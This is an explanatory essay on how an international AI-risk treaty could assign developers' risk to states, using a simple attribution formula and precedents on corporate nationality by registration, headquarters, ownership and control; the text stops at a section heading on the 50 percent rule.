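# Assigning AI Risk to States When Companies and Researchers Cross Borders

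## Why does a country's share of AI risk depend on where its companies belong?

When the parties to a treaty attribute AI risk to states, they decide which state answers for which AI developer. A developer is a company or other organisation that trains advanced AI models. The risks range from deliberate misuse of those models to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Several groups have drafted or proposed treaties against such risks. Some of these treaties would put the same duty on every member, while others would put heavier duties on states that contribute more to the risk, which requires giving each state a number for its contribution. Companies carry out most of the activity that this number is based on, so a state's figure depends largely on which companies count as its own.

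### Duties in proportion to risk

The idea comes mainly from climate law. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, every state must act on climate change, but some must do more than others. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission targets for a list of mostly richer states, as a major example of law that takes unequal means into account. *Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025) proposes a binding AI treaty with tiered obligations, whose design draws on climate accords and arms control.

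Two considerations favour matching a state's duties to its share of AI risk. A state with no AI industry has little reason to accept inspections and costs designed for states that have one, so equal duties would probably keep it from joining. Effort spent where there is hardly any risk is also mostly wasted.

However, obligations proportional to a state's share of risk suit some dangers badly. If a single uncontrolled system could be catastrophic wherever it was built, a state with one percent of the world's risk needs the same prohibition as a state with sixty percent. Proposals that start from this worry tend to set the same limits for every state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous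 research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would require each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions".

A company with ties to two states causes little trouble under a flat ban, because both states can forbid the same thing. Under a treaty that sets obligations in proportion to each state's share of AI risk, the same company may count twice, or each state may attribute it to the other, so that it counts for neither. A treaty that combined one ban for everybody with proportional payments towards inspection would have the same problem with the payments.

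### Companies do most of what a metric would measure

In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, companies account for 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Universities working alone produced one. ("Notable" means that the research group Epoch AI picked the model out by hand, for reasons such as record performance or many citations, so the list is no census.)

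Ownership of the hardware has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the private share of AI supercomputer performance at under 40 percent in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The true shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

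The same *AI Index* chapter counts notable models from 2025 by country: 50 for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea and 1 for the United Kingdom. These counts depend on an attribution rule, so they are not a ready-made measure of national contribution. Stanford HAI looks at the paper that presents a model and credits every country where one of its authors has an institutional affiliation, so a model whose authors work in two countries can count for both. Sorting the same 95 models by the nationality of the companies' shareholders could produce a different table.

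### The formula

A proportional treaty needs a risk metric, meaning a number for how much each state contributes to global AI risk. In its simplest form the metric is a sum over developers:

R(s) = Σᵢ r(i) × w(i, s)

Here R(s) is the total for state s, r(i) is developer i's risk score, and w(i, s) is the share of that score assigned to state s, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The attribution rule is the rule that sets w.

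Suppose the world has two developers, with risk scores of 60 and 40. The second clearly belongs to state B. The first is registered in state A, but its managers are in B. If registration decides, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If the two states split the first developer equally, A gets 30 and B gets 70, although neither developer has done anything different. Under this kind of split, called fractional attribution, each developer's shares add up to 1, so the national totals add up to the world total. The alternative is overlapping duties, which hold both states fully answerable for the first developer. If the formula counted these duties as two shares of 1, the national totals would add up to 160, while the world total is still 100. This double counting does no harm if the duty is to inspect, but it matters a good deal if the parties are dividing a fixed budget or a fixed ceiling on computing power.

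The members' totals also leave out any share of risk that the rule assigns to a state outside the treaty, even though the risk itself remains.

Attribution concerns only w and takes r as given, which is a large assumption. A risk score might draw on a developer's computing power, the abilities of its models and the quality of its safeguards, and outsiders struggle to measure even the first of these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory had between about 0.6 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). The range is wide because it is uncertain how Meta divides its machines between the laboratory and other uses.

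Still, an error of that size changes one developer's score by a factor of less than three, while a change in w can move the entire score from one state to another. A state with a single large developer can drop from the top of the table to zero, so a more accurate r would not settle the argument over w.

### What ties a developer to a state

A developer can have at least six kinds of tie to a state, and they need not lead to the same one.

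- Registration: the state under whose law the founders incorporated the company.
- Headquarters: the state from which its managers run it.
- Owners: the states of the people and companies that hold its shares or can direct its decisions.
- Staff: the states where its researchers work. One might add the states that trained them.
- Computing hardware: the states where the data centres stand.
- Origin: the state where the technology was first developed, even if the company has since left.

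Hardware does not always tie AI risk to a single state. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A single training run can therefore be tied to the state where the data center stands, the state of the company that owns the chips and the state of the AI company that rents them.

In a hypothetical group of three companies, Summit owns all the shares of Bridge, and Bridge owns all the shares of Lab. Summit is a company of state A, Bridge is a company of state B, and Lab, whose engineers train the models, is a company of state C. Bridge and Lab are both subsidiaries, companies that another company controls, usually by holding more than half of their shares. Bridge is also a holding company, which means its business is to own shares in other companies, and it may have no engineers. Summit,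 at the top of the chain, is the ultimate parent. Lawyers would call state A the home state of the group and state C a host state, a place where the group has staff, data centres or subsidiaries.

AI developers can have ties to more than one country. Google DeepMind is a London laboratory inside an American group, and Manus is a start-up whose Chinese founders moved it to Singapore. The shareholders of the ultimate parent company may live anywhere.

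### Three reasons for assigning risk to a state

Which tie between a company and a state should count depends on the reason for assigning the risk to a state. The reason may be that the state caused the risk, that it benefits from the activity, or that it can regulate the activity, regardless of who caused the risk or who profits.

In the three-box example, suppose Lab trains its models in a rented data centre in state D. If the criterion is cause, C is the natural candidate because the engineers work there, especially if C paid for their education or gave the company grants. If the criterion is benefit, it is A, where the profits end up and the shareholders pay tax. If the criterion is the ability to regulate, D is a strong candidate because its officials can cut power to the data centre, but C can also license and inspect the laboratory, and A can pass a law requiring Summit to control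 its subsidiaries. State B appears on the ownership chart, but there is hardly any case for assigning it a share of the risk based on cause or benefit, and only a weak one based on its ability to regulate.

Each reason has a weakness. Assigning risk by cause is difficult because the state usually hasn't trained any AI itself, and it is unclear how much it causes by merely allowing a company to work. Assigning it by benefit gives nearly every state a share if users count as beneficiaries, since OpenAI's products have around a billion users. Assigning it by the ability to regulate rewards governments that stay weak, since a state could avoid a duty by never hiring inspectors.

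The reasons also support different kinds of rule. Causes and benefits come in amounts, at least roughly, so one can imagine dividing them. The ability to stop a training run can't be divided that way, because if C and D can each stop it, each has the whole of that power. Giving each half a duty would encourage both to wait for the other. There is therefore some reason to use overlapping duties in a treaty that assigns risk to get it regulated, and to use fractions in one that divides the costs.

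### A share of risk is not legal responsibility

"Attribution" has an older and narrower meaning in international law, and a large number in the risk metric does not mean that a state has broken the law. The main text is the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts set up by the United Nations to codify international law. The Commission's commentary considers an approach close to the risk metric, in which the law could in theory attribute to a state the conduct of every person or company linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. International law avoids this, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

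Private conduct counts as the state's only in limited cases. Article 4 covers organs of the state, which for AI would include a ministry's laboratory. Article 5 covers bodies that exercise governmental authority under the state's law, but only while they exercise it. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it polices but not when it sells tickets. Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as a company that trains a model on an army's orders.

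Article 8 sets a high threshold. In the 1986 case that Nicaragua brought over the contra rebels, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels, but would not attribute all their acts to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations concerned. State ownership of a company is not enough either. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, a tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had shown that the state used its ownership to direct it. By this standard, an ordinary commercial training run is not an act of any state, even if a government holds shares in the developer.

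Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. The Commission's main example, the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants in 1979, shows two ways a state can become responsible when private people act. At first Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. After its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the occupation itself became an act of Iran.

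The first route, through the state's own failure, is the one that matters for private AI developers. The legal standard is due diligence. A state must make serious use of the means it has to prevent harm from activities under its jurisdiction or control, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this standard to climate change in an advisory opinion. Some participants had argued that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The Court answered that this question does not arise, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, such as by not passing laws to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. States need rules that cover both private and public operators, and they need to monitor and enforce them. The standard is stricter when the harm is more likely or more serious,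 and when the state is more capable. Limited means may lower the standard, but they do not give a state a general exemption, which partly answers the worry about governments that choose to stay weak.

The opinion gives less guidance on numbers. The Court thought it scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to emissions, but the law firm Slaughter and May points out that it did not specify how. Judge Nolte added in a separate declaration that science cannot determine the extent of wrongfulness. The Court itself distinguished scientific attribution, which weighs causes, from legal attribution, which attaches an act or omission to a state. It also held that the duty to prevent harm can arise even where it is hard to identify any particular state's share. Due diligence can therefore be assessed without w. A state may have regulated its developers well despite an enormous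 R(s), or be in breach despite a tiny one because it ignored its only laboratory.

It is unsettled how far any of this applies to AI. The Court's advisory opinion is not binding, and it concerns environmental harm. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) finds it rather restrained on the private sector, at least at first sight, compared with a recent opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Some months earlier, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argued that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. The Court's opinion supports part of that argument, since it treats precaution as a guide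 to due diligence. But the argument also requires applying precaution beyond the environment, which the opinion does not do.

States can agree to more than the general law requires. The International Law Commission made its limits on attribution subject to any specific undertaking or guarantee, so the parties to an AI treaty could accept duties whose extent depends on which developers count as theirs. They would then have to define what makes a developer theirs. The Commission's 2001 articles provide no test for this because the Commission had rejected nationality and incorporation as grounds for attribution.

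## Does a company belong to the country where it is registered or run?

Lawyers traditionally assign a company either to the state where it is incorporated (the registration test) or to the state where it is managed (the headquarters test). Courts and governments developed both tests mainly to decide which state may complain when a company is harmed abroad, which investors a treaty protects and which court can hear a lawsuit. Most of these purposes concern rights and benefits, but a proportional AI treaty would use the tests to assign duties, and some of the original reasoning doesn't apply to duties.

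### A Canadian company with Belgian shareholders

The leading case on registration is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911 to build an electricity business in Catalonia. Its subsidiaries, three Canadian and the rest Spanish, supplied most of Catalonia's electricity when the Spanish Civil War broke out. Belgium said, and Spain disputed, that Belgians had owned most of the holding company's shares since some years after the First World War and held 88 percent when Belgium filed its claim.

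The company stopped paying interest on its bonds during the civil war, and Spain later refused it the foreign currency it needed to resume payments on its sterling bonds. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of these bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, which it did three days later. Trustees then cancelled the shares in the company's subsidiaries that were held outside Spain, issued new ones and sold them at auction to a newly formed company, which took over the whole business in Spain. Canada protested for some years and then gave up. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the Belgian shareholders.

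The Court never decided whether Spain had broken the law, because it held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. A state may normally take up a private person's claim, which is called diplomatic protection, only if that person is one of its nationals. Belgium therefore needed Belgian victims, but Spain had acted against the company, not its Belgian shareholders.

The judges had to decide whether harm to the company counted as harm to its shareholders. International law has no company law of its own, so they relied on rules that national legal systems generally share. In those systems a company is a separate legal person. Its shareholders do not own its property, such as power stations, and normally only the company can sue over a wrong done to it. Such a wrong may cost the shareholders a great deal of money, but it harms their interests without violating their rights. The shareholders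 would have had a claim of their own if Spain had violated their direct rights, such as the right to vote at meetings or to receive a declared dividend, but Belgium had not based its case on those rights.

Because only the company's own state could complain, the Court had to decide which state that was. Under the traditional rule, a company belongs to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office (its official address). Some governments had protected a company only if it was also managed from their country, or if their nationals owned a good part of it. The Court found that no such test of "genuine connection" had won general acceptance, but it still listed Canada's other ties to the company: its accounts and share registers were there, its board had met there for many years, and it had stayed under Canadian law for more than half a century.

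Belgium might still have had a claim if the company had ceased to exist or if Canada had been legally unable to act. But the company still existed, though in receivership, and Canada had chosen to stop pursuing the case. The Court held that a state may drop a company's case for any reason, and that the right to bring it does not then pass to another state.

Belgium's remaining argument was an appeal to fairness. The Court answered that fairness would entitle the owner of 1 percent of a company to protection as much as the owner of 90 percent. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, so many states could bring competing claims over the same event, and a settlement with one would not stop the others. The judges also did not find the result unfair, because people who set up a company abroad usually do it for tax or other advantages and can be expected to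 accept the risks that come with them. The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, although only twelve of the fifteen relied on the reasons in the judgment.

The argument about competing claims also applies well to AI. If a risk metric assigned a listed company's risk to its shareholders' countries, officials would have to recalculate national totals as the shares changed hands.

The argument about fairness does not carry over to AI. The people who chose Toronto bore the consequences of their choice, but when the founders of an AI developer choose a convenient place to register, the burden falls on the state that receives the duty or on the states that live with an unsupervised risk. When Canada lost interest, no other state could step in, and the loss went uncompensated. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a registration state's indifference could leave a developer that no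 government inspects.

### The exception for empty registrations

The International Law Commission, whose articles on state responsibility had avoided corporate nationality, took up the subject in its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection. Article 9 keeps the state of incorporation as the normal answer. It switches to another state only if three conditions all hold:

- Nationals of another state or states control the company.
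- The company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation.
- The seat of management and the financial control of the company are both in another state.

The Commission's main reason was that a state will seldom bother to protect a company whose only link to it is an entry in a register. Adding the registered office to the test hardly helps, because most states require every company they incorporate to keep one, even if it is, in the Commission's words, "a mere sham".

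The holding company Bridge, from the earlier example, shows how strict the conditions are. Bridge is registered in state B, has no engineers or other business there, and belongs to Summit, a company of state A. If people in A manage Bridge and control its money, Bridge counts as a company of A. If Bridge's managers then move to state D while financial control stays in A, the third condition fails and Bridge counts as a company of B again, even though B is the state to which it has the weakest connection. The Commission accepted this outcome because it wanted each company to have only one state. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a group could keep the nationality of a convenient state of registration by placing its managers and its treasurer in different countries.

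Lawyers disagree about whether Article 9 reflects existing law. Enabulele and Ewere (2013), in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, argue that it does not, because *Barcelona Traction* made incorporation alone decisive. The Commission reads the judgment as requiring more than incorporation, and cites the Court's long list of the company's ties to Canada. The judgment can't really settle this, because Belgium and Spain both accepted that the company was Canadian. Judges Petrén and Onyeama pointed out in a joint declaration that the Court therefore did not need to consider the genuine-connection principle.

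In the International Law Commission's debate, one speaker called it an error to rule out dual nationality for companies, because businesspeople quite often form a company in one state and give it a registered office in another. Dual nationality would not be a problem for a treaty with overlapping duties.

### Who counts as a foreign investor

States have since written thousands of investment treaties, which give investors the kind of protection that Belgium could not obtain for its shareholders. Two states promise to treat each other's investors properly, and an investor can often sue the host state directly before a panel of arbitrators. Each treaty has to define which companies qualify for this protection.

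The 1994 treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania defines a Lithuanian investor as any entity established in Lithuania in conformity with its laws, and it defines a Ukrainian investor in the same way. The treaty also covers companies from third countries if Lithuanians or Ukrainians control them.

This definition led to the 2004 *Decision on Jurisdiction* in *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* by the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution. Tokios Tokelės, a printing and publishing company founded in Vilnius in 1989, complained that the Ukrainian authorities had harassed its Ukrainian subsidiary with tax investigations and seizures of documents after it published a book favourable to the opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko. Ukraine answered that, in economic substance, Ukrainians were suing their own government, because they owned 99 percent of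 the company and made up two thirds of its management.

Two of the three arbitrators let the case go ahead. The treaty required only that the company be established under Lithuanian law, and it was. The drafters had used control and headquarters to cover companies from third countries, so the majority inferred that they had deliberately chosen not to use those criteria to exclude Lithuanian companies. The drafters could have added such a limit, as other treaties do. The majority thought arbitrators should not add one afterwards, because investors need to predict which protections they will have.

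Ukraine also asked the tribunal to pierce the corporate veil, that is, to disregard the company and look at the people behind it. The International Court of Justice had accepted in *Barcelona Traction* that judges may do this in special cases, such as fraud or the evasion of legal obligations. The majority found no such abuse. Tokios Tokelės had hidden nothing, and its founders had created it six years before the treaty came into force.

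The tribunal's president, the French law professor Prosper Weil, wrote ICSID's *Dissenting Opinion* in the case. He agreed that the company had done nothing wrong but thought this irrelevant. His colleagues had started from the treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania, while Weil started from the ICSID Convention, the worldwide agreement that created the arbitration system. He argued that two states cannot use a definition in their own treaty to extend the system beyond its purpose. Because that purpose is to protect investment that crosses borders, he considered the origin of the money decisive. In this case, Ukrainians had invested Ukrainian capital in Ukraine through a Lithuanian company.

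Weil saw no reason to disregard a corporate structure in ordinary business law. But he thought economic and political reality should come first when the rights and duties of states are at stake. He warned that governments might otherwise stay out of ICSID or leave it out of future treaties.

By Weil's reasoning, a risk metric should be based on more than registration, because its only function is to assign duties to states. But he also stressed that the facts of this case were undisputed, and he did not want tribunals to search for a hidden reality behind every company. Officials calculating a risk metric would have to do that for every developer with a foreign structure, often against the developer's wishes. The majority's reasoning is more immediately relevant to drafters, because arbitrators may refuse to read anything further into an AI treaty that says only "established under the law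 of".

### Denial of benefits

The limit that the ICSID majority found missing is called a denial-of-benefits clause. It lets a state refuse a treaty's protection to a company that foreigners control and that has no substantial business where it is registered. The majority quoted three such clauses, from the US-Ukraine treaty, the Energy Charter Treaty and the US-Argentina treaty.

Small differences in wording can change which companies are excluded. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause applies when nationals of a third state own or control the company, so it would not stop Ukrainians from suing Ukraine. The treaty between the United States and Argentina also covers companies controlled by nationals of the state that denies the benefits. Even this broader wording might not have excluded Tokios Tokelės. The company had submitted accounts, employment information and a catalogue of its publications,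 and the majority remarked that these seemed to show substantial business in Lithuania, though it did not have to decide the point. The threshold for "substantial" may be low, so an AI developer might meet it with a modest sales office while doing all its research elsewhere.

A denial-of-benefits clause would have a perverse effect in an AI treaty, because the treaty would impose duties rather than grant benefits. The risk of losing an investment treaty's benefits gives a company a reason to avoid an empty registration, but an AI developer that a state disowned would only lose a regulator. The drafters would also need a rule, like the one in Article 9, naming the state that takes over.

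### Moving in time

Companies can also choose a nationality for the treaty protection it brings. The *Tokios Tokelės* majority saw investors' freedom to structure their investments for legal protection as an advantage of its approach. *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia*, decided in December 2015, limited this freedom.

On 29 April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require tobacco companies to sell cigarettes in plain packaging. According to Dorsey & Whitney's *Philip Morris Asia Ltd HK v Commonwealth Australia* (2016), Philip Morris's Hong Kong company acquired the shares of the group's Australian company on 23 February 2011, in an internal reorganisation. This appeared to give the Hong Kong company standing under a 1993 investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. Williams (2016), in *Philip Morris v Australia award released*, dates its notice of arbitration to 21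 November 2011, the day the Australian parliament passed the law.

IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reports that the company described the share transfer as part of a general restructuring of the group, unrelated to the packaging law. The company also said that the Hong Kong company had managed and controlled the Australian business since 2001. The tribunal held that the claim was an abuse of rights and refused to hear it. Conventus Law (2016), a legal news service, explains that the dispute was already foreseeable when the group reorganised. A restructuring before anyone had a claim in mind would have been acceptable.

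This gives an AI treaty only a little protection. The arbitrators could compare the date of a public announcement with the date of a share transfer ten months later. Governments would probably negotiate an AI treaty in public over several years, so a developer could reincorporate long before there was a text. A developer that moved later could cite taxes or a stock market listing as its reason, and either might be true.

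The International Law Commission also relied on dates, but did not consider motives. Under Article 10, a state can normally bring a claim only for a company that was its national continuously from the date of the injury to the date the claim was officially presented. A company that re-forms in another state becomes a new legal person, which breaks the continuity of nationality. Officials can check a date far more easily than a motive, but a risk metric has no injury to set the starting date.

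### Where the managers are

The headquarters test is meant to avoid empty registrations. *Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) describes its European form, the real seat doctrine. Many countries in continental Europe have traditionally applied the law of the state where a company has its central administration, meaning where managers make the main decisions and carry them out day to day. Britain and the United States have preferred the place of incorporation.

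The European Court of Justice has restricted the doctrine inside the European Union because it interfered with companies' freedom to set up in other member states. The doctrine survives for other purposes. In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints by the German office of Jones Day, an American law firm, over a search connected with the diesel emissions scandal. The firm had been formed under Ohio law and had its real seat in the United States, so it could not claim the constitutional protection of a domestic company. Its registration and headquarters were in the same country, as they are for many companies.

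The United States Supreme Court decided what it means to run a company from somewhere in *Hertz v. Friend* (summarised in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013, *Hertz Corporation v. Friend*). An employee in California sued the car rental company Hertz in a Californian court over wages and working hours. Hertz wanted the case moved to a federal court, which can hear such a case if the two sides are citizens of different American states. The lower federal courts decided that Hertz's principal place of business was California, so both sides were Californian and the case could not stay in federal court.

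The phrase "principal place of business" comes from a 1958 statute that made a company a citizen of both the state that incorporated it and the state where that place is. *US Supreme Court clarifies test* (2010), by Nixon Peabody, the law firm that represented Hertz, notes that the test had been muddled ever since. As Milhaupt and colleagues explain, several courts had measured activity, asking whether a company had significantly more staff and operations in one state than in any other. In 2010 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. According to CCBJ's *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, the principal place of business is the "nerve center" where high-level officers direct, control and coordinate the company's activities, which is normally the headquarters.

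The activity and nerve-centre readings can assign the same AI developer to different states. If 900 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work in state C and a dozen senior officers work in state A, the developer belongs to C under the activity reading and to A under the nerve-centre reading. The Supreme Court's nerve-centre reading is simpler to apply, but it ignores where the engineers build the models.

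Moving a headquarters is more expensive than moving a registration. Lawyers can set up a new parent company without any employee moving. To move a headquarters, a company has to persuade its senior people to relocate, or replace them, and it may need visas, offices and new bank relationships. Still, Milhaupt and colleagues judge that the expense is often bearable, and give the example of Shein, a fast-fashion company from Nanjing. In 2019 it put itself under a parent company in the Cayman Islands and moved its headquarters and intellectual property to Singapore, while its network of garment factories stayed in Guangzhou. Manus made a similar move. Managers and intellectual property are easier to move than factories, and an AI developer that rents its computing power has no factories.

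The headquarters is also harder to define than the place of registration, which can be looked up. A company's chief executive may live in one country, its finance director in another and its head of research in a third, while its board meets by video. If weak evidence is enough to prove where the headquarters is, the test can turn back into the registration test. In *Tokios Tokelės* the ICSID majority remarked that the company's headquarters were in Lithuania too, citing the Vilnius address on its registration certificate, statute and investment notices, which is the sort of evidence a company writes itself.

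### Registration and headquarters in a risk metric

The case for registration rests mostly on certainty. In the formula for national risk, registration sets w at 1 for one state and 0 for all the others, so each developer counts exactly once. Anyone with access to the register can check the answer, which leaves rival governments little to argue about, whereas they could argue for years over where a company's managers take their decisions. The state of registration also has some power over the developer, since it can change the company law that governs it. China evidently thinks this matters. Milhaupt and colleagues report that its regulators have been demanding that domestic companies listing shares in Hong Kong be incorporated there or on the mainland, which would rule out the usual Cayman Islands parent.

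The Cayman Islands also show a weakness of the registration test. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, is registered there. The test would assign the parent company's whole score to a place that has little to do with its research or data centres. Because the islands are a British overseas territory and not a state, the score might go to the United Kingdom, or to nobody if Britain did not extend the treaty to them. Neither result makes sense if scores are meant to follow cause or benefit. The islands would also have limited ability to regulate ByteDance, since their registry could strike it off but there would be no data centre there to inspect.

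The drafters also have to say which company a registration rule applies to before it is of any use, because AI developers often belong to groups of companies. Barcelona Traction had Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries, and the Court's answer concerned only the parent company. In the example of Summit, Bridge and Lab, the rule gives state C if officials apply it to Lab, which trains the models, and state A if they apply it to Summit. If the treaty attaches the score to whichever company owns the finished models, the group can change the answer to state B by transferring them to Bridge.

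The treaty would also change states' incentives. Registration is a fair guide to where many companies belong today partly because little depends on it. Once a large score brings burdens, a state inside the treaty has a reason to turn developers away, and a state outside it can collect registration fees without taking on any duty.

The headquarters test is less vulnerable to this, and it fits one reason for assigning risk, the duty to supervise, fairly well. Officers at headquarters can order or cancel a training run, and the state where they live can question, fine or prosecute them. For supervision, that is a much better link than an entry in a register. The test is a weaker basis for dividing costs by cause, because it ignores laboratories and computing hardware abroad. It is also harder to verify, because inspectors would need board minutes and a clear account of who approves large training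 runs, which companies do not normally publish.

An AI rule modeled on Article 9 would assign a company to the state where it is registered, unless the company is an empty shell there, in which case it would be assigned to the state where it is headquartered. This exception would have to be easier to trigger than the Commission's, because Article 9 is used only for the occasional claim that a state chooses to bring, while a risk metric has to assign every developer to a state in every reporting period. "Substantial business activities" would also have to mean a stated amount of research staff or computing power, so that a sales office would not be enough.

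The location of a company's officers does not always show who makes its decisions. Lab may have its own chief executive and board in state C, and all records may place its nerve centre there. But if the chief executive and board need Summit's approval for each large training run, the decision that matters for risk comes from state A.

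## When do owners and controllers decide a company's nationality?

Officials have to check who owns or directs Lab to notice that it needs Summit's approval for its training runs. In an ownership test, they add up shares, while in a control test they identify whoever can direct the company's decisions, however little they own. Governments use both tests mainly in wartime, sanctions and export controls, to find out whether an enemy or a sanctioned person owns or controls a company. The parties to an AI treaty would have the harder task of using them to assign every developer to a state.

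### An English company with German owners

An early and influential control test comes from the House of Lords' *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916). Continental Tyre was an English company, registered in 1905 to sell tyres that its parent made in Germany. The parent held 23,398 of the 25,000 shares. German subjects held the rest, except for one share held by the company's secretary, who was born in Germany and had become British in 1910. The four directors were German, and all of them were in Germany once the First World War began.

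In October 1914 the company sued the car maker Daimler for about £5,600, for goods it had supplied before the war. Daimler answered that paying would be the crime of trading with the enemy. The lower courts ordered Daimler to pay, reasoning that the money would go to an English company and not to its German shareholders.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, threw the case out on a narrower ground. The secretary had started the lawsuit without authority from the directors, who could no longer give it because they were enemies. The result therefore did not depend on the company's enemy character, but Lord Parker, with three colleagues agreeing, discussed it because the question was so important in wartime.

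Lord Parker reasoned from the rule for individuals. An Englishman who chose to live in Germany during the war counted as an enemy for trading purposes, because the rule depended on residence and conduct rather than nationality. A company has no home or loyalties, so Parker took the nearest equivalent to be control, meaning the power to appoint and dismiss the officers, give them orders and call them to account. On his view, a company registered and doing business in Britain is a friend until someone shows otherwise. It takes on an enemy character if the people actually in control of its affairs live in an enemy country or take instructions from enemies.

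Parker treated the shareholders' nationality only as evidence of control. The only friendly shareholder was the secretary, who held one share, so the company might have had to prove that he was not acting for the others. But Parker refused to set a percentage, because a court would have to choose between counting shareholders and counting shares, and a customer about to pay a bill could not be expected to investigate either. He thought only the legislature could set a fixed rule.

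Lords Shaw and Parmoor disagreed with him about control. Parmoor pointed out that the war had suspended the German owners' rights. Any employee in England who contacted them risked prosecution, and a government department had taken control of the company's books, so the owners' wishes could hardly still be the company's. Lord Halsbury, by contrast, regarded the company as a partnership of Germans, and compared its English registration to an English-made bag holding the enemy's gold.

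Parmoor's point matters for AI because, if state C can forbid Lab's managers to obey Summit, Summit controls Lab only as long as C allows it. On Parker's approach, officials would ask whom the managers are actually trying to satisfy. The answer would be a better guide to who approves training runs today, but a worse guide to who could stop them in an emergency.

Continental Tyre could be English by registration and still have an enemy character, so no judge had to decide that it had become a German company. Parker even thought that a company has a nationality only as a figure of speech. Sanctions lawyers still distinguish between a company's registration and its character.

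### "Foreign control" and the second layer

Investment law uses a control test for a different purpose. Article 25(2)(b) of the ICSID Convention lets a company with the nationality of another member state sue a government, and arbitrators have usually decided that nationality by registration or headquarters, as they did in *Tokios Tokelės*. As an exception, a company of the host state may sue its own government if foreigners control it and the two sides have agreed to treat it as foreign. Foreign investors often work through a local subsidiary, which would otherwise have no access to ICSID.

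*TSA Spectrum v. Argentina*, decided in 2008, concerned how far arbitrators should follow the chain of owners under this exception. TSA, an Argentine company, had a concession to manage Argentina's radio spectrum until the government ended it in January 2004. TSI, a Dutch company, owned all of TSA's shares. The investment treaty between Argentina and the Netherlands covered Argentine companies under Dutch control and accepted a holding above 49 percent as evidence of control, so TSA considered itself Dutch for this purpose. Argentina replied that TSI was a vehicle that shared its registered address with some 225 other companies, and that the real owner at the end of the chain was Jorge Justo Neuss, a citizen of both Argentina and Germany.

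Two of the three arbitrators agreed with Argentina. The exception depends on actual foreign control rather than a legal label, and applying it already requires arbitrators to look behind the local company to find its owner. The majority saw no sense in doing that once and then stopping at the next company in the chain. It followed the shares up to Neuss, found no foreign control and refused to hear the case. The wording of the Dutch treaty could not change this, for much the same reason Weil gave in his *Tokios Tokelės* dissent.

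IISD reports that the third arbitrator, Grant Aldonas, found nothing in either treaty that required the tribunal to look beyond the place where TSA's parent was incorporated. He thought his colleagues were substituting their own judgment for that of the two governments. Earlier tribunals in cases against Indonesia, Venezuela and Bolivia had stopped at the first foreign owner, while those in cases against Senegal and Congo had looked further up the chain of ownership. In all of those earlier cases, however, the host state accepted that foreigners controlled the company and disputed only which foreigners. The *TSA* majority had to decide only whether the controller was foreign at all, so it never had to choose among foreign states.

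In the example of Summit, Bridge and Lab, Aldonas's approach ties Lab to state B, where its immediate owner, Bridge, is registered. The majority's approach ties Lab to state A, the home of its ultimate parent. The majority's approach suits a risk metric better, since Bridge makes no decisions and any group can insert another company like it. But the ultimate parent can change without any change in the laboratory. By TSA's own account, its ultimate owner in 1997 was the French company Thomson-CSF. In early 2002 its owners were Neuss, the French group Thales and a French citizen, and by the end of 2004 Neuss owned the shares. An ultimate-parent rule would have moved TSA from France to Argentina in those seven years, though it remained an Argentine company with a Dutch parent throughout.

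The case also shows what happens when a company's ultimate ownership is unclear. TSA told the arbitrators that the French citizen, Jean-Nicolas d'Ancezune, had rights to 75 percent of the top company's shares under a private arrangement with Neuss. When asked about the arrangement, TSA gave few details and no evidence, so the tribunal relied on the registered shareholding. The burden of proof fell on TSA, which lost its right to sue. An AI treaty could put the same burden on developers but, as with denial of benefits, it would need a different penalty.

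### The 50 percent rule as an algorithm

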